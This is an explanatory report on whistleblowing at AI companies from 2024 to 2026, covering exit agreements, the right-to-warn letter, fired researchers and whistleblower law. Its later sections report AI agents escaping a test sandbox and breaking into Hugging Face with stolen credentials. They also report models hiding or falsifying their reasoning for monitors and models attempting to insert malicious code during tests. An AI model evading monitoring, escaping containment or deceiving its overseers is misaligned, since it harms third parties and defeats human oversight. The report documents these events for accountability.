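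Piper's first article appeared on 17 May, and Altman responded the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the clause should not have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have," in the message quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Vox then published company papers that made it harder to believe Altman had not known. He had signed the incorporation documents that allowed OpenAI to take equity back, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the exit agreements. Gizmodo concluded that the papers suggested Altman did know. They show that he had the chance to know, but chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely. The dates are more damaging, because OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February,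 yet Lightcap was still signing agreements with the same language on 29 April.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo probably kept his. The company also dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing clauses, unless it had also promised not to criticise them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

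OpenAI did not withdraw its confidentiality agreements. The memo did not mention tender offers, so former employees who still held units had to trust the company to let them sell.

### The thirteen signatories

Less than two weeks later, on 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published the right-to-warn letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

| Employer and status | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
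|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | None | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 (Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler) | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 (Neel Nanda, who had also worked at Anthropic) | None |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 (Ramana Kumar) | None |

Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI, and those who still worked there signed anonymously. Kokotajlo said the current employees feared retaliation. Nanda was the only signatory who publicly criticised the industry while still employed in it. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Leike and Sutskever did not sign it.

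The letter argues that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account. It says the companies have a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are, but only weak duties to share any of it with governments and none to share it with the public. The letter doesn't accuse any particular company of doing anything dangerous. Warren and Trahan wrote that its signatories had announced they had "lost confidence" in OpenAI, but those words came from Kokotajlo's email to his team.

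Employees know some of this, but confidentiality agreements stop them from telling anyone except the company that may be ignoring the problem. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. For example, an OpenAI researcher who thought a model needed another month of testing would have struggled to find any rule to cite.

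### The four principles

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. The first would bar a company from making or enforcing any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and from punishing such criticism by interfering with vested pay. This would have ruled out the main threat in OpenAI's exit agreement. It covers only criticism related to risk, so a company could still forbid a former employee from criticizing its marketing.

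The second asks for an anonymous way to take concerns to the company's board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The process has to be "verifiably" anonymous. Employees who have heard a story like that of the Acuren spreadsheet in Alaska won't just take the company's word that a hotline is anonymous.

Under the third principle, companies would support open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns about risks with the same three recipients and with the public. Employees would still have to protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.

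The fourth is the most contentious, because it would stop companies from punishing people who publish confidential information about risks. It applies only after other processes have failed, and employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Once a company has an adequate anonymous process that reaches all three recipients, employees should start there. Until then, they "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

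Suppose an employee learns that a model gave working help with cyberattacks in an internal test, and that managers plan to launch it anyway. The third principle would let her say publicly that she thought the launch unsafe, but not publish trade secrets to prove it. The fourth would let her publish the confidential test results, but if the company had an adequate process for raising concerns, she would have to report them there first and could publish only if that failed. She could go straight to the press if the company had no such process, as long as she left out details the warning did not need, such as how the model was built. A company that dislikes leaks would therefore have a good reason to set up a process its employees trust.

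### Vagueness, trade secrets and security

OpenAI said in response to the letter that it was proud of its safety record, that "rigorous debate is crucial", and that it would keep engaging with governments and others. It also pointed out that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline, Newsday reported. Anthropic and Google did not immediately respond to Verma and Tiku.

Some outsiders thought the employees had said too little. The technology newsletter Platformer headlined its article *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* People had raised similar doubts before the letter. In the discussion under Saunders's resignation notice, one reader suggested that there might have been no leaks just because there was nothing interesting to leak, and that people had left over ordinary office politics. Another commentator, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that people who really believed their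 employer was about to destroy humanity would break their agreements rather than post cryptic messages.

That last argument assumes that the people who resigned were certain of disaster. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster in several years has good reason to quit, but much less reason to let a lawsuit bankrupt them this month. Confidentiality agreements explain the lack of detail better, though only partially. By June OpenAI had released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it, so they could give opinions freely but still could not reveal internal facts. Kokotajlo, who had never made that promise, was also bound by confidentiality.

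Another reader of Saunders's notice guessed that there were many smaller problems to reveal rather than a single shocking fact. That guess fits what came out later about a skipped review, a rushed week of tests, and a shortage of compute. People in that position struggle to write a convincing warning because each problem sounds minor by itself.

Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. AI companies spend heavily on methods that a competitor could copy from a short description, and the facts that would best support a safety warning, such as how a model behaved in a test, may reveal how it works. Warnings can also create a security problem, because anyone who publishes a way around a model's safeguards to show that they are weak also shows criminals how to get around them. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's second post asked whether there was a middle ground that would keep information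 like this from the public while still holding companies accountable.

The signatories had tried to provide one by proposing that most such information go to the board, regulators or an expert body before the public. But the letter does not define an "adequate" process or specify who decides that one has failed. A board might investigate carefully and conclude that the employee is mistaken, and the employee might call that a failure. An employee who gets a reply as uninformative as the one the FAA sent Joshua Dean would have to guess whether the fourth principle now protects her, and if she guessed wrong, she could lose her job and be sued.

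The first principle has few of these problems. A company does not need a lifelong ban on criticism to protect its model designs, because the confidentiality agreement already covers them.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a formal complaint alleging that the company's contracts were illegal. Shortly after, on 1 July 2024, their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote about the complaint to the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting concerns to regulators, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

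Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists the four violations that Kohn alleged. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also had to keep the agreements secret and give up any government reward for reporting.

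OpenAI had withdrawn the non-disparagement clauses more than five weeks before Kohn's letter. Kohn asked the SEC to fine companies even for violations they had since corrected, and to make them tell past and present employees that the illegal terms were void. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency.

The SEC could act on the complaint, but not on fears about future AI systems. However, the complaint had little to do with whether OpenAI's models were dangerous. Even if the SEC had upheld every point, it would have established only that the contracts were unlawful.

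### Questions from Congress and Saunders's testimony

Charles Grassley, a Republican senator with a long record of defending whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements, records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the number of SEC investigations the company had faced. His staff had asked for documents twice in July without getting them. Altman replied publicly the same day that he wanted current and former employees to "feel comfortable" raising concerns, and repeated that OpenAI had dropped the clauses in May. Grassley later backed a bill to protect AI employees, and *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, links the bill to this letter.

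Warren and Trahan sent more searching questions a week later. OpenAI had told other senators that its hotline, the Integrity Line, had opened in March 2024 and took anonymous reports about AI safety. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone who used it had faced discipline. They also asked which document would prevail if the employee handbook allowed a disclosure and an employment contract forbade it. If the contract prevailed, Altman's assurances and the new handbook would give employees little protection.

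That summer, Saunders said he had resigned because he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*). On 17 September, he told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods OpenAI's systems had vulnerabilities that "would have allowed me or hundreds of other engineers" to get past access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

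He was describing his own workplace, and an outside expert with access to OpenAI's records could have checked the claim. He gave no dates or documents, and his statement does not make clear whether he had reported the vulnerabilities to anyone at OpenAI. He described them only in general terms and in the past tense, so he could warn the senators without telling a thief how to get in.

Saunders also said that Superalignment's leaders and many of its researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". This supports Leike's account, though both men came from the same team. Saunders said OpenAI had pioneered some of the tests for dangerous abilities, but had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour and might miss such an ability in a future model. He asked Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for whistleblowers, and third-party testing.

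### What the companies adopted

By August 2024 OpenAI had gone some way towards the first three principles, at least on paper.

| Principle | What OpenAI had done by August 2024 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism over risks, and no threat to vested pay | Dropped the clauses, released most former employees and promised not to cancel vested units. Mutual agreements remained | Mostly |
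| Anonymous reports to the board, regulators and an independent body | Opened the Integrity Line, which takes reports about AI safety | Partly; no independent body announced |
| Open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Wrote into its handbook that employees may report to any government agency, and banned retaliation for raising issues internally | Partly; no announced right for current staff to go public |
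| No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information after other processes fail | Announced nothing comparable | No |

Press coverage did more than the letter to bring about the largest of these changes. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses 12 days before the letter appeared, after Vox published the documents, and had opened the hotline two months before that. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*, Hilton said the company deserved credit for dropping the clauses, but that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed information. Only the letter's fourth principle would have removed that fear.

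Google DeepMind and Anthropic had less to change, if Piper was right that other leading AI companies did not threaten vested equity as OpenAI did. But leaving equity alone is not enough to adopt the letter's first principle, which rules out agreements against risk-related criticism whether or not money is attached. One critic asked Anthropic to explain when it had asked people to sign non-disparagement agreements, and to stop requiring them to keep such agreements secret.

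The signatories set up no register of companies that had accepted the four principles, and no way to check whether a company kept to them. Employment contracts are usually private, so in late 2026 it is still hard for outsiders to tell which of the principles any of these companies fully honours. OpenAI's exit agreement was also private, and it stayed hidden for years until one employee refused to sign it.

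## AI company employees' warnings in 2025 and 2026

The people who warned about OpenAI in 2024 mostly described harms that had not happened yet, but one did happen in July 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for a task, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Two employees had already told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its tests properly, so their warning can be compared with an actual failure.

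### The emails before the Hugging Face breach

AI companies test an agent's hacking skills in a sandbox, a set of computers cut off from outside systems. A capable agent may find a way out, so staff also need to watch it, for example by reading its commands or the reasoning it writes as it works.

Months before the breach, the two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives because they worried that monitoring during tests of the company's newest models was too weak, both for judging how advanced the models were and for keeping them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards. The *New York Times* saw the messages and reported on them on 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of that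 story.

It is unclear which executives replied. Employees told the *Times* that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. A Chinese summary of the story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), includes this detail.

The warning largely matches what went wrong. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Better monitoring would have helped with the signs that OpenAI missed, but less with those that staff saw and did nothing about.

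In late October OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). That would have given staff more than a day to shut the agents down. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, when it already knew what to look for, and the next escape may look different. The result also means little without the number of false alarms, because people who get hundreds of alerts a day stop reading them.

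Months before the attack on Hugging Face, the two employees identified a weakness that contributed to it and told people who could have fixed it, though they did not predict the attack itself. Ed Pierson also warned a senior executive before the first 737 MAX crash, but about a different fault from the one investigators blamed.

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman about the emails. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned the emails. The new letter requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, though only a committee can compel a company to answer. The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight.

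### Three researchers and the outside evaluators

OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the breach. On 12 September Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". Later that month Brockman signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers two days after Brockman signed.

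| Researcher | Relevant work | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Point of contact for METR | OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR; he says talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Agreements between companies to keep AI reasoning readable | OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety groups; he says he removed sensitive details first |
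| Jasmine Wang | Safety research | She accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no details. Constantin writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

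In the case of Korbak and Balesni, the two sides seem to agree that the firings were about conversations with outsiders, but they disagree about whether those conversations went beyond the researchers' jobs. Comparing the messages with OpenAI's written rules could probably settle that. However, OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and some of the messages may no longer exist. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but in this case they may also have erased the record that would have cleared the researchers.

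On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that the company's statements about their dismissal had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to let outside monitors in, as it had promised, and to preserve its ability to monitor its models.

Koch and his two co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for doing so. Their argument is fair only if the promise covered what the researchers shared, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. Whoever was right, an employee whose job is to talk to METR now has a good reason to tell it less.

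### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

OpenAI had fired another critic nine months earlier. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode", which would allow sexual content. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president for product policy, opposed it and raised concerns about child safety. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence.

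The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story using anonymous sources, reported that a male colleague had accused Beiermeister of sex discrimination. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she told the newspaper, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

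An outsider knows that she objected and that she lost her job within weeks. That could happen because the company wanted to get rid of a critic, or because it received an honest complaint about an executive who happened to be arguing over a product. A head of product policy spends much of the job arguing over products, so almost any dismissal of one would come soon after an objection.

Proving whether she discriminated would not settle the matter either. If she did, managers might still have forgiven the same conduct in another executive who caused them less trouble, and if she didn't, they might have sincerely believed her accuser.

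An investigator would want to see the complaint and its date, the messages between the managers who made the decision, and how OpenAI had treated other executives facing similar accusations. OpenAI holds all of this and has a legitimate reason to keep it private, because the colleague who complained is entitled to some privacy. Nothing has come out in Beiermeister's case like the email in which Stuart Sneed's supervisor asked for grounds to fire him.

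Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody could prove her dismissal was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still at the company. Outsiders would find it just as hard to prove that it wasn't retaliation. Her original objection is easier to test, because researchers can measure how easily children get into such a mode once it is available.

### Zoë Hitzig and Mrinank Sharma

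Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI because it was bringing advertisements to ChatGPT. In a *New York Times* essay, she wrote that she did not object to advertising itself, but thought OpenAI could manipulate users if it sold advertisements using what they had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs. She did not trust the company to keep its promises, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*.

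Tangermann pointed out in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman had described advertising as a "last resort" two years earlier. That is weaker than a promise never to advertise, so OpenAI had changed its position without strictly breaking its word. Anyone can see whether ChatGPT shows advertisements, but finding out how OpenAI uses private conversations to choose them would require access to its systems. Hitzig was mostly worried about what OpenAI would do later, once it depended on advertising money.

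Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had worked on chatbots' tendency to flatter users and on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. His resignation letter of 9 February warned that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises".

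One sentence in Sharma's letter was more directly about Anthropic. According to The American Bazaar, he wrote that during his years there he had often found it difficult to "let our values govern our actions". The publication took this as a hint that Anthropic's conduct differed from its public statements. That may be right, but the quoted passages name no decision, model or date, so an inspector would not know which records to ask for. Sharma must have learned a good deal about the company's safeguards in his job, and a confidentiality agreement may explain why he gave no examples, but readers learned almost nothing about Anthropic from the letter.

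Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* preferred Hitzig's warning for this reason, calling the danger she described "real and imminent". Neither resignation had much effect in Washington. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic seven months later, in early September 2026, got far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff had absorbed it but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns,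 warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

He also wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Two colleagues largely confirmed this while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

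Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, while Coxon's deadline was about 2030. Their broad agreement shows only that people at Anthropic hold this view. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Neither the two employees nor the survey respondents could check their predictions against a laboratory's records.

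Marks added that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments. Anthropic and Meta reported such escapes by their models during internal tests. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most of these actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

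Coxon had less to report about Anthropic's own conduct than his post suggested. He said in an interview published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what the race would do to it, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His prediction is plausible and resembles what happened at Renton, but it isn't a report that Anthropic had skipped a particular check.

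Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Jan Leike's May 2024 post drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter drew about one million in its first two days. Fortune (2026), which made the comparison, noted that Coxon's argument was not obviously new and that more senior people had already made it. But his timing was better, since many readers heard his warning after a failure. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had gotten into real computer systems without permission.

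Politicians responded too. Three senators with very different views on AI backed the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October as the council considered a package of AI safety bills.

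### Anonymous employees and unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

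Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. In the replies Axios quoted, neither spokesperson disputed that employees were worried. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point about internal models, because unreleased models carried it out.

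A report like this is very different evidence from a signed complaint with documents. People knew Erika Cheung's name and her job at Theranos, so they could judge what she could have seen. Her account directed inspectors to particular records, and at Holmes's trial a hostile lawyer could question her about the limits of her role. Nobody can question Axios's sources in this way. Readers can't tell how many of them ran the tests and how many heard about them from colleagues. If ten people heard the same alarming presentation, all ten can confirm that it took place, but they are describing only one set of test results. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so two dozen of them can't show how common the worry is among thousands of employees.

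Anonymity has advantages too. People will tell a reporter things they would never say under their own names, particularly a few weeks after OpenAI fired three researchers over their contacts with outsiders. The reporter knows who the sources are and can compare their accounts. Two dozen people at two companies can also reveal a pattern that one complainant would miss.

An anonymous source can also supply documents. The two OpenAI employees who spoke to the *New York Times* did not give their names publicly, but the reporters saw their emails, which dated from before the breach. Their warning is therefore stronger evidence than a signed letter such as Sharma's. An employee who gave a regulator the logs of a test in which a model hid its reasoning would be even more useful, because an expert could try to repeat the test.

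### Which warnings outsiders could check

The table sorts these warnings by whether they concerned a particular defect or event, a commitment, or the general direction of a company or the industry.

| Warning | Content | What could be checked | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI employees, before the July breach | Defect: weak monitoring of tests | The emails and OpenAI's monitoring records | Largely a match |
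| Beiermeister, by January | Defect: risks to children from a planned product | Whether children can get into adult mode | Open; the reason for her dismissal is disputed |
| Hitzig, February | Commitment: OpenAI's assurances about advertising | How the company uses private conversations | The advertising plan was public; her main fear concerned the future |
| Sharma, February | General judgement | Almost nothing | No specific claim to test |
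| Coxon, September | General judgement | What his colleagues believed | Two colleagues largely agreed; the forecast remains open |
| Three fired researchers, October | Commitment: access for outside evaluators | What they shared, and OpenAI's rules | Disputed |
| Anonymous employees, November | General judgement, with some test results | The companies' test records | No public check |

The warning that best matched a failure stayed inside OpenAI until two months after the breach, while the one that reached more than 100 million people gave few details that anyone could check. This is partly because confidentiality agreements restrict sharing facts more than sharing opinions, so detailed warnings tend to stay in internal channels, where managers can ignore them without anyone outside noticing.

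### Other reasons for leaving

People resign from AI companies for many reasons, and a public warning can make an ordinary departure look principled. Rivals offer good researchers a lot of money. Some people leave because managers gave computing power to another team, or because they disagree about which research will work. A resignation that goes viral may also help someone raise money or find a job at a campaign group. Hitzig objected to a business model, and a reader who thinks advertising is a reasonable way to fund a chatbot might see this as little more than a disagreement over strategy.

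Coxon's finances are a useful test of this view. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before their shares vest. He left after four, when the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, so he gave up a possibly large sum. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might benefit if Anthropic did badly. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, and a campaign to slow the whole industry would be unlikely to help his OpenAI shares.

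Departures also can't explain the warnings from people who kept their jobs, such as Hubinger and Marks. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. That is a hundred times as many as signed the right-to-warn letter. But current employees have their own interests, and some critics suspect that talk of extinction is a way to advertise how powerful the technology is. Coxon anticipated this suspicion and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

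How much an employee's motive matters depends on the warning. Even if the two OpenAI employees had hated their managers, the company's monitoring would have been just as weak, and the emails would still show that executives knew of the concern. With Sharma's letter or Coxon's forecast, readers have to rely mostly on the writer's judgement and honesty. Coxon's lost shares are decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, but they are not evidence of whether AI will kill anyone by 2030.

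## What legal protection AI employees have

Whether the law protects an AI employee who reports a danger depends largely on where she works and whom she tells. Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company helps train an unreleased model. In tests, the model has learned to get around its monitoring software, and she thinks it could carry out a hugely damaging cyberattack if staff keep using it inside the company. Her managers have seen the same results and disagree, and they aren't breaking any law. She wants someone else to examine the results, and she wants to keep her job.

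### California's SB 53

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so the engineer most likely works there. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, forbids companies that train the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

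The engineer's job may exclude her from protection. The act covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may not include an engineer who trains models, even if she noticed the problem first. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

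The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe there is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

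The cyberattack she foresees is on that list, but to be protected she would have to expect damage on that scale. An employee who foresaw only a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not qualify. Because the act counts harm from each incident separately, it also leaves out harm that builds up across many users, such as the risks to children that Ryan Beiermeister raised at OpenAI.

If the engineer qualifies, she may tell her supervisor, a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, the state attorney general, or "a federal authority". The act doesn't define "federal authority", so it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts. The act doesn't protect her if she tells a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

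SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the act itself, which may be more useful. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the engineer's company had promised to finish certain tests before using a model widely, and skipped them, it would have broken the law however small the danger was. Employees outside the act's narrow definition could report that too, under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. The engineer should therefore read her employer's framework before she does anything else, though a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less in it.

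The burden of proof is the same as under the aviation and pipeline laws. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An analysis for the California Legislature dates the Assembly's amendments to 5 September 2025, 24 days before the governor signed the act. *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also criticized the act but credited it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees their rights. The narrow definition of a covered employee seems the more serious fault, because a worried engineer can gather more evidence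 about a danger but can't easily change her job description.

### Channels inside the companies

SB 53 also sets a minimum standard for internal channels. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously and must give the employee who reported a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those accused in the report. With monthly updates, Ed Pierson would at least have known whether Boeing had carried out the review he asked for.

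OpenAI's Integrity Line already did part of what SB 53 requires. But the process the act requires goes no further than the company's directors, while the right-to-warn letter called for one that also reached outsiders.

Companies must remind covered employees of their rights, but the act doesn't require them to publish their whistleblowing policies or say how many reports they receive, so outsiders can't properly compare one company's channel with another's. From January 2027 the attorney general must give the legislature and governor an annual summary, with names removed, of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summaries will show how often employees complained to the state, but not how often they had already complained to their company.

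### New York

The engineer would have a stronger claim if she worked in New York. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law used to protect only current employees who reported an actual violation that endangered the public, according to JD Supra's *Employers Beware*. An amendment took effect on 26 January 2022, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York Expands Whistleblower Protections*. The law now also covers former employees and many contractors, and a reasonable belief in a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety is enough even if nobody has broken a rule.

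An AI employee in New York could report her concerns to a supervisor or a public body, though she would usually have to try her employer first. Her protection wouldn't depend on her job title or on whether she feared 50 deaths or five. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* explains that she would have two years to sue and could ask for a jury. A company that lost could face a civil penalty of $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier AI company, but it could also face punitive damages, which might be large enough to matter.

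New York also has a law specifically about frontier AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended version the following March. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendments removed a section that protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says lawmakers had already removed the protections at an earlier stage. The final Act doesn't include them, but section 740 provides much of the same protection.

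### The European Union

The European Union opened a reporting channel for AI employees before it protected the people who might use it. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the European Commission launched a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. The tool belongs to the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it.

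According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can send documents anonymously and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox. American laboratory regulators often have no way to ask follow-up questions about anonymous complaints.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which requires member states to forbid retaliation, has covered reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026, the date given in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out that anyone who used the EU's reporting tool in its first eight months, before that date, risked retaliation without the EU's legal protection.

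Even now, the tool may not help the engineer. It is for reporting breaches of the AI Act, which largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so her report about an unreleased model might not describe a breach. She could send the report from San Francisco, but a European ban on retaliation would probably do little to stop a Californian employer from firing her.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

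No federal law protects private-sector employees simply because they report a danger from AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, which might help an engineer whose employer lied to investors about a model. Otherwise she has to rely on state law.

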